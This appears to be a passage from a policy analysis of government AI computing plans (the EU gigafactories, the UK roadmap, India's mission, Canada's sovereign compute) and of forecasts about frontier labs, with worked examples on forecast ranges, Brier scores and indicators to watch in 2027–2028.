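Better foresight might not have changed the outcome much. Japan opened a large public AI computer in 2018 and still has no frontier lab. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, several times Britain's whole Sector Deal, so the British government could not have matched it even with perfect foresight. Britain could have given its researchers a machine like Japan's several years before Isambard-AI fully opened in 2025, and asked its competition authority to examine the ties between cloud companies and AI labs when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019.

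## Forecasts and strategies made now

Governments that gave computing power little thought in 2018 have since made it one of the largest items in their AI budgets. They are committing more money than before, again based on forecasts of what the industry will need and who will supply it.

### What governments are buying

The table lists six current plans, with the computing capacity each government wants and the public money behind it.

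| Government | Plan | Computing target | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None, but faster permits for data centres and power plants | Little, since companies pay |
| European Union | AI Continent plan, April 2025, and gigafactory call, July 2026 | Up to seven sites with at least 600,000 accelerators in total | Up to €10 billion, mostly not yet firm |
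| United Kingdom | Compute Roadmap, July 2025 | Twenty times more public AI computing by 2030 | Up to £2 billion |
| China | AI Plus initiative, August 2025 | None, but AI devices and agents in over 70 percent use by 2027 | No figure |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | More than 38,000 GPUs for hire | 104 billion rupees, over 40 percent of it for computing |
| Canada | AI for All, June 2026 | Partnerships for 850 megawatts by 2030 | More than C$2 billion for computing |

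The European programme is the largest public effort on the list. A "gigafactory" is a data centre big enough to train frontier models. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four sites with at least 75,000 accelerators each and three with at least 100,000. Companies will build and run the sites, and the public side will pay by promising to buy computing time. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) reports expected funding of €10 billion in public money and €20 billion from private investors, and notes that the chips will still be American.

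Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future. Member states should match it, and the rest of the funding depends on a long-term EU budget that they have not yet agreed on. Eighteen states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Bids were originally due in November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets a deadline of 4 February 2027 for one of the two lots, because some states needed more time to finish their budgets.

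The full €30 billion is about $34 billion, by DW's (2026) conversion. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so even if all the money arrives, the seven sites together would come to slightly less than one gigawatt. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach about 186 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If each of the 600,000 European chips were as fast as four H100s, the gigafactories would add about 1 percent to that.

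Britain's roadmap would give its researchers computing capacity equivalent to about 109,000 chips of the kind used in Isambard-AI by 2030. That would be a great improvement for universities, but it equals only 0.6 percent of the capacity the world already had in 2025.

*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, by the news agency ANI (2026), lists 20 Indian foundation models chosen for support and 237 projects with subsidised computing. The government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours by August 2026. That is over three times what DeepSeek reported for the final training run of V3, though India divided it among many projects, and it would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for only about ten days. Indian demand at the subsidised price therefore still seems small, though the total may leave out some of the time promised to model developers. In October, Business Standard's *Successful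 GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the companies supplying the mission's chips were likely to look for customers abroad.

Canada is an example of how slowly governments can deliver such money. In December 2024 the government promised C$15 billion in loans and investment for data centres, but the scheme never launched, according to The Logic (2025), a Canadian business news site. The 2024 budget included a C$2 billion computing strategy, but the government did not open its programme for a public supercomputer until April 2026. The programme offers up to C$890 million over seven years, according to Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026). In the two years between the budget and the launch, the cost of a leading training run would have grown nearly sixfold on Epoch AI's trend.

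China and the United States rely less on public computers. The American plan contains more than 90 federal actions, many of which remove obstacles for companies that were already investing more than any government. China's planners mainly want people and businesses to use AI. Their target of 70 percent adoption by 2027 has the same weakness as the old target for the core AI industry, because the result depends on what officials count, such as whether they include every phone with an assistant.

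### Computing power in the place of data

In 2018 a typical strategy had a chapter on data and a sentence or two on chips. Canada's current plan still describes data as "a strategic national asset", but it provides C$200 million for health data and ten times as much for computing. In 2018 Europe planned shared industrial data spaces, and its most expensive AI project now is a set of data centres.

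The shift from data to computing power brings governments closer to what developers need, but countries with public data centres won't necessarily produce leading companies. Owning chips gives little more protection from competitors than owning data did, because any company with money and an export licence can buy chips. A large computer lets a country's researchers take part in AI development, as Japan's did, but others can buy a larger one.

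Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that India has overcorrected. He says that computing gets cheaper without public help, chips wear out within a few years, and India's real advantage is its many languages, which foreign companies have little reason to record. Hall and Pesenti made the same argument about price in 2017, and it is flawed for anyone trying to match the frontier, where spending rises as prices fall. It is much stronger for a country that wants a good speech system in Santali or Bhojpuri. The computing for that fixed task gets cheaper with waiting, but nobody else is likely to collect the recordings.

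These plans' reliance on a few foreign suppliers is a more serious weakness. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including several EU members, and the letters would not have protected Europe from it. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took full effect.

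India is spending on chips as well as computers. Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) reports a budget of 1.27 trillion rupees for the new semiconductor programme, about twelve times the AI mission's. Chip factories take years to build, so the programme will do little for Indian model developers this decade.

### A few labs pull away

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, makes the most detailed forecast of rapid change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts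 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems independently. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the causes multiply, the part due to AI is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. METR would not have been surprised by a total anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same sum then gives 1.2 to 2.4. At the lower end, AI is a useful tool for researchers. At the upper end, it may already be starting to improve itself faster than people could.

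This forecast concerns when a capability will arrive. To conclude that a few labs will pull away, one must also assume that the leaders speed up more than their followers. Measured in months of ordinary progress, the gap after t months is

gap = starting gap + (leader's speed − follower's speed) × t

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If the leader works at 1.7 times the ordinary speed and the follower at 1.0, the gap grows to 15.4 months after a year. If the follower also uses good AI tools and works at 1.5 times the ordinary speed, the gap grows to only 9.4 months. Theft or copying could shrink the gap at any time, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system.

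The group's forecasts have changed a great deal. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered the length of task such a system must manage from three years of human work to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings of task length, or six months at the rate he then assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Yet even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that METR estimated three months later.

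This surprise probably reflects both rapid change in the world and overconfident forecasts from the model. The November update uses six methods, most of which give dates in 2027, but several rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for agreement between sources gives the six together only about as much weight as 1.2 independent methods. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their dates, probabilities and mistakes, which few governments have done.

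### Models become interchangeable

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the opposite view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a company that makes a breakthrough in models may suffer a winner's curse, because its work is one copy away from becoming a commodity. On this view, profits move to companies that own customer relationships, private data or cloud services. Amazon's release of its first open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026 offers some support, according to the account in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects AI news. Amazon can afford to give a model away because it earns money from the computers on which customers run models.

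A standard economic model of competition between products of different quality shows where this forecast should hold. If a cheaper model is available, the most a customer will pay extra for the better one is roughly

extra price per task = reduction in failure rate × cost of a failure

Suppose the better model fails on 5 percent of tasks and the cheaper one on 10 percent. If a failed programming task wastes $20 of an engineer's time, the customer will pay up to $1 more per task for the better model. If a wrongly sorted invoice costs 2 cents to fix, the customer will pay up to a tenth of a cent more. Models can therefore become interchangeable for sorting invoices while the leading developers still charge programmers high prices.

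As models improve, more tasks move into the invoice category, but customers also attempt harder ones where failures are expensive. The forecast will be right if customers run out of valuable hard tasks before the labs stop improving their models. Nadella's company, Microsoft, would gain from cheap models, as Amazon would, and it also owns a large share of OpenAI.

### The strongest models stay inside

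Axios has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. A company might keep such a model to itself for several reasons. Customers can distil it, criminals can misuse it, and its own researchers can use it to build the next one. If AI speeds up research as much as Lifland and colleagues think, each hour of scarce computing may be worth more in the lab than on the market:

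keep the chips for research when value of an hour inside > revenue from an hour outside

The comparison explains why a lab might restrict how much it sells, but not why it would sell nothing, because a finished model can serve both purposes. Anthropic also needs customers to pay for the computing it has committed to buy. Labs are more likely to keep selling weaker or later versions, with longer delays.

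Safety worries could also lengthen the delay. AI Forecast Ledger lists reports that Anthropic had postponed training its next model and would wait 14 days before using new models to improve AI. It adds that OpenAI had endorsed a slower pace without giving specifics. Outsiders can hardly test this forecast because the evidence comes mainly from the companies and their employees. If a rival released an equally strong model, the others would face heavy pressure to sell theirs.

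### States take control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have some form of project to build general AI by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that no government would leave a decisive military technology to start-ups with poor security.

Governments have moved in that direction, though in smaller steps. The United States already decides which foreign companies may buy advanced chips, and in August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. Canada's new strategy sets up a C$500 million fund that can buy shares in AI companies, and cites France, Japan and the United States as examples. In June 2026 the news site Digital Journal reported that Anthropic had cut access to some models over an American "national security" order. In the same week, the site's article *Canada cannot rent its AI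 future forever* (Sandle 2026) argued for domestic computing power. Canada's strategy had already warned against platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw.

Licences, shareholdings and orders are very different from a government running a lab. The American government has bought AI services and regulated exports without taking over a developer, and it lacks the staff to run one. A major attack or accident could change that within weeks, so the forecast is plausible, but its timing is hard to predict.

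These forecasts can all be partly right. The labs might pull ahead of their competitors, keep their best models to themselves, accept government supervision, and sell last year's models at commodity prices. For each forecast, the table covers the questions that would have exposed the main errors of the 2016–2019 strategies.

| Forecast | What it extends | Measure it may overweight | Reaction it may leave out | Who supplies the evidence |
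|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few labs pull away | Recent gains from AI that writes code and runs experiments | Speed of coding, which is easier to count than good judgement | Rivals copy the methods, or developers slow down on purpose | METR and Anthropic, for the most part |
| Models become interchangeable | The falling price of a given ability | Test scores and numbers of tokens | Labs sell their own applications and cut off firms that compete | Cloud and software companies that want cheap models |
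| The strongest models stay inside | The present delay between internal use and release | Hardly anything, since little is public | A rival releases its model, or investors demand revenue | The labs and their staff |
| States take control | Export controls and public shareholdings | Announcements and budgets | Companies move work abroad or go to court | Governments and firms that sell "sovereign" computing |

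Lifland and colleagues state the condition about a slowdown openly, as Kai-Fu Lee stated his assumption that no new breakthrough was coming. Such a condition is worth checking first, since it can fail even if the rest of the argument is sound.

### A forecast for 2030 and its margin of error

In a forecast that matters for public spending, ISED's strategy for Canada says the country's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. It says that estimates vary but gives no range. The British government forecast a similar need, at least 6 gigawatts, for a population two-thirds larger.

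McKinsey's 2018 forecast for AI chips turned out almost four times too low. If the Canadian figure were wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the need would lie between

5.5 / 4 ≈ 1.4 and 5.5 × 4 = 22 gigawatts

| Need in 2030 | Cost at $38 billion a gigawatt | Share met by the planned 850 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 gigawatts | $52 billion | 62% |
| 5.5 gigawatts | $209 billion | 15% |
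| 22 gigawatts | $836 billion | 4% |

At the low end, Canadian-controlled data centres would supply most of the market and might struggle to find customers, while at the high end they would supply very little of it. The government's latest promise faces the same uncertainty. In its November 2026 budget it offered to help Canadian AI companies get 500 megawatts of computing through guarantees and advance purchase agreements. If demand is low, taxpayers will have guaranteed purchases that nobody needs. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) compares the 500 megawatts with the 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity Canada has now. Sean Mullin, who helped design the country's computing strategy, told BetaKit that 500 megawatts would be a lot today but perhaps a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

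The fourfold range is too crude in at least two ways. First, it applies the error in McKinsey's seven-year forecast to a Canadian forecast that looks only about four and a half years ahead. A fourfold error over seven years is about 22 percent a year if spread evenly. Over four and a half years, the same yearly error comes to a factor of 2.4, which gives a range of about 2.3 to 13 gigawatts. Second, the high end of the fourfold range would take about a seventh of Canada's total generating capacity of roughly 150 gigawatts, and the country could not give that much to AI by 2030. Demand on that scale would move abroad or go unmet.

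A single past miss is a weak basis for any range. Suppose that forecasters have made n similar forecasts, and that nothing distinguishes the next one from the others. The chance that its error will exceed all the earlier ones is

1 / (n + 1)

With one earlier miss, the next forecast has a one in two chance of falling outside the range. A ministry would need nine comparable forecasts to bring the chance down to 10 percent. McKinsey's miss is also not a random example, because it came just before the biggest surprise in the industry's history. Forecasters who have just watched demand surge may now overestimate it instead. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far too much cable, partly because they believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that it was doubling about once a year.

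Published forecast ranges still tend to be too narrow. In April 2025 McKinsey forecast that AI data centres would need $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030, with a low scenario of $3.7 trillion and a high one of $7.9 trillion. The high scenario is only about one and a half times the central figure, so an error like the one in 2018 would put the true figure far outside the range.

### Writing forecasts that others can check

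Strategies should separate targets from forecasts. Canada's target is for 60 percent of its businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent, which requires the share to grow by about 20 percent a year for nine years. The forecast behind that target would give the number of businesses expected to use AI with the new programmes and the number expected without them.

Forecasts should avoid the phrase "up to". The Canadian strategy forecasts that AI adoption will help create "up to 250,000 new jobs" by 2031, and any number from zero to 250,000 would fit.

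Forecasts should give a probability, a date and a definition. The 5.5-gigawatt forecast might have read: "We think there is an 80 percent chance that Canadian companies will use between 2 and 13 gigawatts of AI computing at the end of 2030, counting capacity they rent abroad." The last clause fixes what is counted, which matters because the definition behind China's output figures later changed.

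**Keep score.** A simple measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

score = (probability − result)²

Lower scores are better. A ministry that gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25, so a ministry with a higher average would have done better that way.

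A forecast is more useful if it states what would change its conclusions and when its research ended. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, began its AI scenarios by listing 25 factors that could shape the outcome. It also published a cut-off date of April 2025, so readers know which events the scenarios could not have considered. By contrast, Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reports complaints from opposition politicians and independent experts that the Canadian strategy was "very short on details".

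Canada could commit money in stages, guaranteeing 100 megawatts at a time and releasing the next part only when companies have filled the last. This costs more per megawatt and loses time if demand booms, but it limits the loss if the forecast is far too high.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Most of the following indicators use figures that outsiders already publish. The thresholds are judgements, set far enough from present values that ordinary fluctuations should not cross them.

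| Check by | Observation | Present value | Forecast it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | METR estimates that AI multiplies a leading lab's pace of progress by 3 or more | About 1.7 | A few labs pull away |
| December 2027 | The best Chinese model trails the best American one by more than 12 months | Seven months on average | A few labs pull away |
| December 2027 | Open-weight models take more than a quarter of companies' spending on models | 11 percent in 2025 | Models become interchangeable |
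| June 2028 | Two of the three leading labs use a model internally for more than a year before selling it | Months | The strongest models stay inside |
| December 2028 | A government controls a frontier lab, or must approve each customer for its best model | Neither | States take control |
| December 2028 | The same three labs take over 80 percent of companies' spending on models, and China remains 4 to 12 months behind | 88 percent in 2025, and seven months | None, because little has changed |

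The last row is the naive forecast. It has a good chance of being right over two years, especially about market shares, but it would miss the kind of abrupt change that the 2018 strategies failed to predict.

Outsiders measure the gap between Chinese and American models using public releases. If American labs start to hold back their best models, Chinese developers will appear to catch up even if they are falling behind. An analyst who sees the public gap shrink should therefore check how long the labs are waiting before release. If the wait is short, models are becoming interchangeable, but if it has grown to a year, the public gap no longer shows who is ahead.
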